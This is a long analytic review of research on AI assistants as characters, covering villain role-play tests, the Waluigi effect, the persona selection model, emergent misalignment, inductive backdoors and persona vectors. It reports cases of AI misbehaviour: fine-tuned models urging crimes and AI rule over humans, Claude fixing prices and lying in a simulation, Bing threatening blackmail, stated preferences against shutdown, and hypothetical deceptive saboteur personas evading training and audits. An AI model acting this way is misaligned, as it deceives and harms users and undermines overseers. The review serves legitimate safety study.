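A model can also speak as a character instead of writing about one. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether models can play villains as well as heroes. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort characters from a large collection of fiction scenes into four moral levels, from moral paragons such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* to villains such as Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones*. Only 2.6% of the characters were villains, so they chose 200 characters from each level for the test.

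The prompt told each model that it was an expert actor and gave it a profile of the character and the start of a scene. Another language model then looked for places where the performance did not match the profile and gave each a severity from 1 to 5. The final score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T,$$

where $D$ is the sum of the severities, $D_m$ is the worst single one and $T$ is the number of times the character speaks. A performance with four speeches and two mistakes, of severity 3 and 1, would score $5 - 2 - 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3$.

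| Moral level | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Most of the drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, so even selfishness without malice seems to make a character harder to play. The models had particular difficulty with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced scheming with open aggression. A model's general ranking as a chatbot did not predict well how it would play villains. GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, played villains best, with a score of 2.96.

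Yi and colleagues attribute the models' trouble playing villains to safety training, which teaches models to be honest and considerate. This is plausible, and the kinds of traits the models struggle to portray support it. But manipulation may be harder to act because the character says one thing and wants another. Villains are also rare in the source collection, and if they are similarly rare in training text, the models have had less practice with them. The judge is also a language model and may itself misjudge villains. Running the same test on one model before and after its safety training would distinguish the first explanation from the others.

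This score measures how a model portrays characters, so a low score doesn't show that a model is good, nor does GLM-4.6's relatively high score show that it is wicked.

### Requested characters and the default persona

Character.AI, a website where people create chatbots for others to talk to, gives an idea of which characters users want models to play. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026) covers 2,135,118 English greetings, the opening messages that creators write for their chatbots. Lee and Joseph collected the greetings between July 2024 and January 2025 by starting from users on the home page and following links to other users, so popular creators are probably overrepresented.

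At least a quarter of the chatbots are based on existing stories or celebrities. Anime and other animated series account for 39% of the interactions with these chatbots, and video games for 17%. The most popular chatbot in the data is Scaramouche, from the game *Genshin Impact*, with 457 million chats. Sukuna, from the anime *Jujutsu Kaisen*, is second and greets users with "Bow down before me, you fool." Alice the Bully, with 259 million chats, and a psychologist, with 197 million, are also in the top ten.

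Lee and Joseph also grouped the greetings by trope after hiding the names. Secret crushes at school, mafia romances and arranged marriages were among the most popular. People who checked a sample agreed with the assigned trope 69% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, so Lee and Joseph trust the relative sizes of the groups but not the exact percentages. In another hand-labelled sample, the greeting made the user less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of cases and more powerful in 16.8%. The choice between counting chatbots and counting interactions also matters here, because 1.6% of the chatbots receive over 80% of the interactions.

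Anyone who sampled replies from such a site would find a lot of contempt and bullying, and most of it would be there because users had asked for it. If $r$ stands for a kind of request and $k$ for a trait, the share of replies that show the trait is

$$P(k) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(k \mid r).$$

Users determine $P(r)$, the mix of requests. Suppose a model gives villainous replies to 90% of requests for a villain and to no other requests. On a role-play site where 30% of requests are for villains, 27% of its replies would be villainous. On a coding site where 0.1% of requests are for villains, the same model would give villainous replies only 0.09% of the time. The model's default is the value of $P(k \mid r)$ for ordinary requests, which in this example is zero on both sites.

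Stories written on request have the same problem. A thriller needs a murderer, and a model that writes a convincing one has only done what the user wanted. In CroCoSyn, the model even writes as an invented scriptwriter rather than as the Assistant.

The choices that a request leaves open are somewhat better evidence. A third of CroCoSyn's prompts don't specify the protagonist's gender, and none of CASPER's story instructions specify whether the ending should be happy, sad or unresolved, although the individual prompts may hint at it. If a model makes the same choice across many genres and wordings, that is a real habit of its writing, but it could apply only to fiction. A model that resolves every plotline in its stories might not be equally thorough when helping a user with a tax return, so its work on tax returns has to be tested directly.

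## The theory that an AI assistant is a character, 2022 to 2026

A chat model writes a murderer's lines in a thriller the same way it writes tax advice, one token at a time. Since 2022, several writers have concluded that the Assistant giving the advice is also a character, which developers have set up the model to play in almost every conversation. If they are right, the characters in the training text affect much more than the fiction a model writes, because the Assistant is partly made from them.

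### Simulators and role-play

As the blog Astral Codex Ten explained in 2023, people who worried about advanced AI in the 2010s mostly imagined three kinds of system: agents that pursue a goal on their own, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. In *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that language models like GPT-3 are none of these.

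janus compared such a model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a falling rock and a person running for a bus, and they have no stake in whether the person catches it. Similarly, a model that predicts text can write an ambitious villain's clever plans and then write the villain's downfall, because stories about ambitious villains often end that way. janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. On this view the goals belong to the simulacra, and one simulator can produce simulacra with opposite goals.

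Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, turned this into advice on how to talk about chatbots. They allow words like "believes" and "wants" for the character but not, in any literal sense, for the model. A few months earlier, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened one user with blackmail and told another that it loved him. Shanahan and colleagues attribute such episodes largely to archetypes in the training text. In their view, the model will play the rejected lover if a conversation starts to resemble a love triangle, and the rogue AI if it turns to an AI under threat.

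Shanahan and colleagues also point out that a model doesn't settle on one character in advance. Suppose a user plays twenty questions with a chatbot, which has to "think of" an object. The chatbot gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without picking an object, then names one that fits when the user gives up. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. They think a model's character is likewise a set of candidates that shrinks as the conversation goes on. The example is slightly dated, because a model that reasons privately before answering can write down an object first, a remedy Shanahan and colleagues mention in a footnote.

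Shanahan and colleagues conclude that there is no true voice under the characters and that the simulator has no goals. But their paper is mostly about base models, so this doesn't necessarily hold after months of reinforcement learning. They also concede that the distinction between having goals and playing someone who has them matters less once the chatbot can send real emails.

### The Waluigi effect

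Earlier in 2023, Cleo Nardo published *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, apparently the first text in this line of thought to use narratology explicitly. The name comes from Waluigi, Luigi's scheming counterpart in Nintendo's games. Nardo claims that training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it.

Nardo's example is a chatbot called Bob, whose prompt shows him agreeing that croissants are terrible and that a patriot should eat only a full English breakfast. A reader who found this dialogue on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob lives under a tyranny that dictates what people eat for breakfast, and that he secretly loves croissants. A model trained on novels would also give this some probability, so its version of Bob is a mixture of a sincere croissant-hater (the luigi) and a secret rebel (the waluigi).

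Nardo gives three reasons to expect this, and describes them as one reason put in three ways:

- Rules tend to appear where people break them. A forum that bans talk of pink elephants has probably had some.
- A character takes a lot of information to describe, but an opposite takes very little more, because only the signs of the traits change.
- Stories pair protagonists with antagonists. Roger and Anita in *101 Dalmatians* are kind, love dogs and want a family, and then Cruella de Vil arrives, who is none of those things.

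The last reason comes from narratology and recalls Greimas's scheme, in which an opponent hinders the subject. This pattern is a reason to expect a villain to appear in the story, but not to expect the hero to become one. Cruella, for example, is a different person from Roger and Anita. Bob's secret rebellion needs a less common kind of plot, in which a character is in disguise.

Nardo also argues that a luigi can change into a waluigi but not back. A waluigi can pretend to be a luigi, so polite replies are only weak evidence against a waluigi, while one openly villainous reply rules out the luigi. Suppose that each starts with a probability of 50%, that the luigi is always polite and that the waluigi is polite 95% of the time. Twenty polite replies in a row lower the waluigi's probability only to 26%, but a single rude reply lowers the luigi's to zero, where it stays whatever replies follow.

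Nardo conjectures from this asymmetry that a long enough conversation will eventually end with the waluigi, but that doesn't follow. If a model draws each reply from such a mixture and updates the mixture as it goes, the results are the same as if it had picked one character at the start, with the same odds, and stuck to it. At most half of the conversations in the example could therefore ever turn rude, however long they ran, or at most 2% if the waluigi started at 2%. Users can raise these figures by provoking the chatbot, but the increase then comes from the provocation rather than the length of the conversation.

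Nardo's evidence is a collection of Bing conversations in which the chatbot became hostile and never became friendly again. But people post the conversations that go wrong, and a hostile reply stays in the text the model is continuing, so almost any theory of text prediction would lead us to expect more hostility. Fiction also has plenty of villains who reform, such as HAL in *2010*.

The argument about post-training is weaker still. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's replies and training favours the kind that score well. Nardo reasons that a deceptive waluigi would give the same good replies as a luigi, so RLHF selects for both and may even make chatbots worse. But if the two behave identically in training, nothing in the training would favour one over the other, and if the waluigi sometimes slips, training would penalise it. RLHF could therefore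 fail to remove a perfect deceiver, which is worrying, but Nardo doesn't show that it would make one more likely. Nardo also cites experiments by Ethan Perez and colleagues in which models expressed a preference not to be shut down. That preference isn't really the opposite of being helpful, and a model could have picked it up directly from stories about AIs.

### A character with most of the details missing

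nostalgebraist (2025), in *the void*, an essay of about 17,000 words, asked where the Assistant's traits come from. When developers first had a base model play a helpful AI assistant, no such assistant existed, so the training text had no examples for the model to imitate. The developers supplied a few adjectives, such as "helpful" and "harmless", and the model had to make up the rest. In replies to readers of *the void*, nostalgebraist attributed most of the noticeable traits of today's assistants either to early choices by developers, some of them thoughtless, or to models filling in what nobody had specified. Part of the filling comes from what people have written about earlier chatbots.

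Under this theory, text about AI matters more than text about villains in general. Anyone using the theory to measure a corpus would want to count news stories about Bing and forum complaints about ChatGPT as well as science fiction.

A reader's comment on nostalgebraist's essay explains how such text could matter even though post-training is much stronger. Many different characters would behave well throughout training, including some that are only pretending, so post-training can't select among them. The training text may determine which one the model ends up with.

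Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with nearly everything in the essay except the idea that writing about future misalignment has a substantial effect. nostalgebraist does not want people to stop discussing the risks, but worried that the essay itself would add to the problem. As a remedy, nostalgebraist proposes that developers imagine an AI worth having around and describe it in as much detail as people already use to describe AIs that go wrong.

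### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues gave these ideas a name, the persona selection model, and a more careful statement. They claim no originality for the ideas themselves. The theory has four parts:

1. Pretraining teaches a model a range of characters, with some more probable than others as candidates for the Assistant.
2. Post-training changes those probabilities. Each training example makes characters who would have given that reply more probable and the others less so.
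3. The result is still a range of characters, so chance and the conversation so far affect which one a user meets.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

On this theory, one can forecast the effect of a training example by asking what sort of person would reply that way. Marks and colleagues apply this to emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples. They also expect that a model trained to answer "I don't know" when it does know but has instructions to keep quiet will become more willing to lie in general, and that training it to answer "I can't say" would be safer.

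They do not claim that the Assistant is a single consistent character, that it explains everything a model does, or that post-training teaches nothing new. For example, post-training teaches models Anthropic's format for using software tools, which no character in the pretraining text knew. They also do not claim that models always stay in character. Some assistants, when asked to repeat a word like "company" over and over, eventually produce text that resembles their training data, which no helpful person would do.

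Some of the evidence offered for the theory is behavioural. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Any theory in which models imitate human text would predict the first example, but the second is harder to explain unless the model was playing a character.

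Other evidence comes from models' activations. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotional content could be detected as accurately in the activations of base models as in those of versions trained to follow instructions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, could still push the finished model towards the same traits when taken from early in pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that the main direction separating the Assistant from other characters already exists in base models.

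These results are good evidence that post-training reuses traits learned in pretraining, but weaker evidence that it selects an existing character, since a developer could also build a new character from those traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors* concludes that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume", but a model can have one direction for cruelty and another for kindness without pretraining having determined which the Assistant will show.

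Marks and colleagues list several observations that the theory doesn't easily explain. Models that can do advanced mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that it does, answered no, then apologised and changed its answer to yes. Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, and it's hard to see why the Assistant would find gibberish persuasive.

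Defenders of the theory explain inhuman behaviour by saying that the model is trying to portray the Assistant and doing it badly. A character in a novel may say that water boils at 50°C because the author doesn't know any better. They compare gibberish to the effect of getting the author drunk. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, where the model's limits are easy to test separately. It is too convenient as a general defence, because almost any inhuman behaviour could count as bad acting.

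### Whether the Assistant explains everything

In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with its competitors and lied in negotiations. Marks and colleagues use cases like this to ask where a model's goal-directed behaviour comes from. If it all comes from the Assistant, then making an assistant safe is a matter of giving one character good intentions. They describe several possibilities and do not choose between them:

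| View | What pursues the goals | What someone who understood only the Assistant would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The Assistant; the model just runs the simulation | Very little |
| Router | Also a simple mechanism that switches between characters | Goals that the switching serves |
| Actor | Another humanlike character, who plays the Assistant | The actor's own aims, if they affect the performance |
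| Narrative | Arguably the story that the model is continuing | Where the plot is heading |
| Masked shoggoth | The model itself, a creature with alien goals behind a friendly mask | Possibly the most important things |

The router is the least familiar of these, and Marks and colleagues give an example. A model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user is deceived even though neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, and an auditor looking for signs of a dishonest character would find none.

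The main argument for the operating-system view is that adapting an existing character should be simpler than developing goals from scratch, much as evolution turned the same forelimb into a wing and a flipper. Pretraining has already given the model a flexible way to imitate people who pursue goals, and post-training mostly rewards replies that a helpful, knowledgeable person could give.

However, neural networks with no pretraining have learned to play Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a character. The more reinforcement learning developers use on a language model, the more room there is for it to develop similar behaviour that doesn't come from a character. Marks and colleagues write that the theory did not seem to become less useful in 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression that no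 measurement supports.

They also report an experiment on a text in which a user, not the Assistant, flips a coin to choose the Assistant's next task. The task is an easy probability question if the coin lands heads and writing a script for poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The text breaks off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 combinations of tasks, the model usually favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model stayed near 50%.

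So the finished model is not a pure predictor, which would give heads and tails equal probability for a fair coin. A shoggoth that shares the Assistant's preferences would explain the result, and so would traits of the Assistant leaking into everything the model writes. If the disliked tasks were mostly harmful, as in this example, the model may only have learned to avoid harmful text. Repeating the experiment with pairs of harmless tasks, one liked and one disliked, would test that.

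Critics outside Anthropic are more doubtful. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can easily select traits like helpfulness, but calls it risky to rely on this for superintelligent AI because the theory is already incomplete. In April 2026, nostalgebraist wrote in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that assistants' characters seem to become less coherent as models become more capable. If so, it will be harder to predict a model's behavior by asking what the Assistant would do, even if there is no separate agent behind the character. Anthropic, in its shorter summary of the theory, *persona selection model*, is confident that the theory captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure that it is complete or will stay accurate.

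### Selection as Bayes' rule

Marks and colleagues describe post-training as evidence that shifts probabilities, which makes it natural to write the theory as Bayes' rule. Let $P(c)$ be the prior, the probability before fine-tuning that the Assistant is character $c$. The fine-tuning data $F$ consist of prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and replies $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Then

$$P(c \mid F) = \frac{P(c) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, c)}{\sum_{c'} P(c') \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x_i, c')}.$$

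The numerator is the character's prior probability times the chance that this character would have given all the replies. The denominator is the sum of that product over all the characters, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, the Assistant could be a careful professional, a careless joker or a saboteur. A user asks for an ordinary program, and the reply in the training data contains a security flaw the user didn't ask for. The saboteur would include such a flaw 60% of the time and the professional 1% of the time.

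| Character | Prior | Chance of a flaw | After one episode | After two episodes | After two, with the saboteur's prior halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professional | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Careless joker | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Saboteur | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

After two episodes, the top of the fraction for the saboteur is $0.02 \times 0.60^2 = 0.0072$. The joker's product is 0.0008 and the professional's is 0.00009. The three add up to 0.00809, so the probability of the saboteur is $0.0072 / 0.00809 \approx 0.89$. The chance that the next program has a flaw rises from about 3% to 54%.

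If the developers had filtered the pretraining text to lower the saboteur's prior to 0.01, with the difference going to the professional, two flawed episodes would still have raised the saboteur's probability to 0.80. To keep it at 0.02 after both episodes, they would have had to cut the prior by a factor of about 400. At best, the prevalence of saboteurs in the corpus helps a forecaster estimate the prior, and a small amount of revealing fine-tuning data can overwhelm that prior.

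The prior is the probability that the Assistant is a saboteur, so counting the saboteurs in a corpus isn't enough to estimate it. The prior could be low in a corpus full of spy novels if the text never connects saboteurs with AI. The corpus also affects the middle column, because a model learns from text how saboteurs behave. A useful measurement would therefore record what saboteurs do as well as how many there are.

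The formula also accounts for the models that learned to write insecure code without becoming more broadly harmful when the prompts asked for such code. If the user requests a flaw and all three characters would comply 95% of the time, the episode does not change their probabilities.

By the same arithmetic, the prior does matter when the fine-tuning data fit two characters equally well. A patient saboteur would write the same good programs as a professional, so if the data contain only good programs, halving the saboteur's prior probability also halves its final probability. Ordinary tests of a base model might not reveal such a difference in priors. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), models given different pretraining scored much the same on tests of values until post-training, when most of the gap appeared.

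The example depends on three doubtful assumptions. One is that the episodes are independent, but examples from one dataset usually share a format and a source, so the hundredth adds much less evidence than the first. With thousands of independent flaws, the formula would make the saboteur almost certain, but real models trained on thousands of flawed programs still give ordinary answers much of the time.

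It also assumes a fixed list of characters. A beginner who has never heard of security might account for the flaws better than any of the three characters listed, and adding the beginner would change every number in the table. The list doesn't include a router or a shoggoth.

Finally, the example assumes that training approximates Bayesian updating. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of this view somewhat too strong, partly because of results like the coin flips. Bayes' rule also leaves out how large a step training takes and how often it repeats the same data. Ten passes over the same two episodes provide no more evidence than one, but they usually change the model more.

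## How fine-tuning changes a model's character, 2025 to 2026

The saboteur in that example comes from a real experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with replies containing security flaws that nobody had asked for or pointed out. GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, as intended. It also began to recommend crimes and say that AI should rule over humans, though the training data contained nothing of the kind. Betley and other researchers have since changed models' characters by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, old bird names and film plots, and some have tried to predict the change before training.

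### Insecure code

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes the discovery as an accident. The researchers wanted to know whether models can describe habits they learned in fine-tuning. When asked, the model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its alignment with human values at 40. The second rating made the researchers curious enough to try some ordinary questions, such as what it would wish for.

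After GPT-4o was fine-tuned to write insecure code, about 20% of its answers to a small set of questions were harmful. This often-quoted figure depends on questions chosen because they bring out the problem. On a larger set, 5.9% of the answers were harmful, and the original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a weaker effect, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the question asked for code.

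Loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation for the broad change in the model's behavior. The fine-tuned model still refused to give a recipe for napalm, and models that the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions than it did. A team at OpenAI later found the same broad change in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

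### The same code with a reason

Betley and colleagues used two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the same insecure programs, but the user asked for them and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a computer security class. Neither control made GPT-4o broadly harmful. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original data had its strongest effect on GPT-4o and one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

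By Bayes' rule, the stated reason matters because a flaw that the user asked for is hardly evidence of a bad character. The result can also be explained without characters, since the original model presumably gives insecure code a higher probability when the user asks for it, so training has less to change. Both explanations predict the result of the control. Researchers could distinguish them by choosing requested and unrequested flaws that are equally improbable under the original model and checking whether the difference remains.

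The control can also lead to harmful answers. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the dataset with legitimate reasons. It gave almost no harmful answers to the usual questions, but 7.1% of its answers were harmful when the context resembled the training data. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. GPT-4o trained on the dataset with legitimate reasons also stayed near zero, at 0.3%. So in GPT-4.1, the stated reasons seem to have confined the change to certain contexts rather than prevented it.

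Diluting the insecure code with good examples, or training on good examples afterwards, had a similar effect. The models passed the standard tests but failed when the questions looked more like the bad part of their training data. Anyone measuring a model's default character therefore needs both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data.

### Old bird names and the Terminator

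Harmless data can change a model's character. For *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give outdated names when asked for a bird species. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), the 208 names came from an 1838 edition of John James Audubon's *Birds of America*. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 behaved as if it were living in the 19th century in conversations unrelated to birds. The effect was much weaker in open models.

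Marks and colleagues cite an example in which the model said that the United States has 38 states. The country had 26 states in 1838 and 38 only between 1876 and 1889. One answer is weak evidence, but it suggests that the model picked up a vague impression of the past rather than working out the book's date. Marks and colleagues explain this result the same way they explain the insecure code result: a person who uses these names probably lived in the 19th century, so the Assistant probably did too.

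Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on personal details that are individually harmless but together fit Adolf Hitler. The model took on his persona in contexts that resembled its training. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated this, their models gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time in such contexts, but only 11% of their answers to general questions were harmful. A model can evidently claim to be someone without behaving like him, so an audit should measure both.

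The Terminator experiment is the clearest case in which a known fictional character seems to have shaped what a model inferred. In *The Terminator*, set in 1984, a machine comes from the future to kill Sarah Connor. In *Terminator 2*, a machine of the same type comes to protect her son. The researchers fine-tuned a language model only on benevolent goals that match the protector's. When they told the model in a prompt that the year was 1984, it adopted the killer's goals.

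Nothing in the fine-tuning data showed the killer, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned about the films. The result resembles the Waluigi effect, in which training for one character makes the opposite one easier to produce. But the films contain both machines and give a date for each, so the model could have produced the killer without a general tendency towards opposites. Repeating the experiment with a hero who has no evil counterpart would help to distinguish the two explanations.

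The experiment also shows the limits of a label. "Rebellious machine" describes one Terminator but not the other, and a forecaster would have needed to know the plot to see why 1984 mattered, because neither the label nor a count of such machines includes that information.

### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for these changes inside the model. They first showed that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance made it broadly harmful, as insecure code had. Fine-tuning it on correct advice about the same subjects did not.

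They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock:

$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i(a)\, d_i.$$

Here $a$ is the activation, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is a direction and $f_i(a)$ is how strongly the corresponding feature is active. The network learns to reproduce $a$ accurately while keeping nearly all of the $f_i(a)$ at zero. This usually makes single features easier to interpret than the individual numbers in $a$. Wang and colleagues trained their network on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text and obtained 2.1 million features.

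Next, they ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 most interesting features whose average activity had risen. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations, counted the harmful answers, and kept the ten features that produced the most without making the model incoherent.

The strongest of the ten is the "toxic persona" feature. It responds mostly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and in chat data to prompts written to get around a model's rules by giving it a persona to play. Raising the feature in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers in the style of a comically evil character, while lowering it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their harmful answers. The change in its activity also separated every harmful model in the study from the harmless ones.

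Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm, satire or fiction. One activates on long passages of sarcastic bad advice, and another on conflict in fan fiction. Some models may therefore have drawn more on a joker who recommends terrible ideas than on a villain. Compared with models trained on subtly wrong advice, those trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers and had more activity in one of the sarcasm features.

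Wang and colleagues chose the ten features for their ability to cause harm, so their results don't show how often an arbitrary feature would do the same. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this in three smaller open models. Features picked at random from those that had changed most produced coherent harmful answers in at most 0.2% of cases on average, compared with 2% to 5% for features picked by their descriptions. The descriptions therefore helped identify harmful features, though most of the features picked this way still did very little.

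Reinforcement learning provides more evidence for a persona. Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, so the training supplied a score but no villainous text to copy. The model still became broadly harmful, and its private reasoning sometimes included references to playing a "bad boy persona".

The toxic persona feature might also serve as an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the ordinary tests still found no harmful answers. Harmful answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The damage was also easy to reverse, at least on these tests. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the harmful answers to 0.1%.

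### Persona vectors

The toxic persona feature turned up in a search. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, starts from a trait that someone has already named. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, stresses that the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the description and writes opposed instructions, such as to be cruel or to be kind, along with questions that give the trait a chance to appear.
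2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. The researchers record its activations at one layer, average them over each reply, and then average over all the cruel replies ($\bar{a}_+$) and all the kind ones ($\bar{a}_-$).
4. The persona vector is the difference, $v = \bar{a}_+ - \bar{a}_-$.

To forecast what a dataset will do, the researchers compare its replies $y_i$ with the replies $y_i'$ that the model would have given to the same prompts $x_i$ before training:

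$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl( a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, y_i') \bigr) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and cruel replies averaged (5, 2) while kind replies averaged (1, 2). Then $v = (4, 0)$, so only the first number matters for cruelty. If a dataset's replies average (3, 7) and the model's own replies average (2, 3), the forecast shift is 3 − 2 = 1. The larger change in the second number could be medical vocabulary, and it doesn't affect the forecast. Subtracting the model's own replies matters because a dataset of questions about murder trials would otherwise score high on cruelty whatever the answers were.

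Chen and colleagues tested three traits (evil, sycophancy and making up facts) in two models with seven and eight billion parameters. The further fine-tuning shifted a model along a trait's vector, the more strongly the model showed that trait afterwards, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. This shift can only be measured once fine-tuning is finished, so it can't be used to forecast the trait. Another measure, $\Delta P$, can be calculated before fine-tuning, and it was also higher for datasets that went on to produce more of the trait.

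These correlations are high partly because the researchers wrote many of the datasets to show a trait at graded strengths. A developer's real datasets would differ less from one another, and mostly in ways other than how strongly they show a trait. The vectors also overlap. Vectors for the wrong trait still correlated with the outcome at between 0.34 and 0.86, so a rise along the evil vector doesn't always mean that the model became more evil. Forecasters also can't make a vector for a trait they don't think of, and nobody would have thought to make one for living in the 19th century.

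A single direction for harm may not exist. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied a related kind of direction, computed from models that had already become harmful. In Olmo 3.1, the direction from bad medical advice was similar to the one from bad financial advice (cosine 0.77) but unrelated to the one from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice reduced its harmful answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. An auditor who relied on the wrong direction could therefore make a model worse.

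### Forecasting where the harm appears

Li and colleagues propose predicting harmful answers from how similar a new prompt is to the training data. They averaged the original model's activations on the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 other prompts was from that average. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the same models before fine-tuning.

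The correlation is for averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where the method worked best, so a forecast for a single prompt would be less accurate. A bigger limitation is that, in the main version, the distance depends on the training prompts and ignores the replies, so good and bad advice on the same medical questions would give the same distances. The method can therefore suggest where harm will appear if the data are harmful, but finding out whether they are harmful requires something else, such as a persona vector or a person reading the examples.

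Li and colleagues use the same measure to argue against the evil-persona explanation. When they instructed the original models to be evil, distance from the training data had almost no correlation with harm on average (−0.08), though the correlation ranged from −0.66 in one model to 0.69 in another. They conclude that fine-tuned models have not become evil in general. This seems right as an argument against a single evil persona that appears in every context. It is a weaker argument against the idea that a model has several personas and that the context affects which one appears, as Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest.

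Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a regularity that applies to several models at once. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, in many different ways, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. They converted each rate to a scale on which 50% is 0, 84% is 1 and 16% is −1, using the inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ of the normal distribution. The rates then fell close to a straight line:

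$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

For example, if the intercept $\alpha$ is −1 and the slope $\beta$ is 0.5, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 31% of the time. The line differs between pairs of subjects but is mostly the same across models. A line fitted on four models explained a median of 67% of the variation in the fifth model's unsafe answers and 94% of the variation in its sycophantic ones. There were exceptions, such as one pair of subjects for which the slope was 0.16 in Olmo 3 and 0.39 to 0.66 in the other models.

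This forecast requires measuring the trained model on the subject it was trained on, so it can't replace a forecast from the training data. But it could save a developer from testing every subject separately.

Other patterns don't carry over between models so well. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how attributes in a persona prompt, such as a willingness to take risks, change a model's answers before and after assistant training. The training strengthened the effects of some attributes much more than others. After the researchers accounted for a second model's overall responsiveness, knowing the first model's pattern added almost nothing to their predictions about the second. A forecaster can expect to repeat at least some of the measurements for each new model.

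### Whether trope counts could do as well

Corpus prevalence alone could not have predicted any of these results, because it is the same for a given model whether developers fine-tune it on insecure code, secure code or the names of birds. Counting the characters portrayed in the fine-tuning data wouldn't help either, since none of those three datasets has any.

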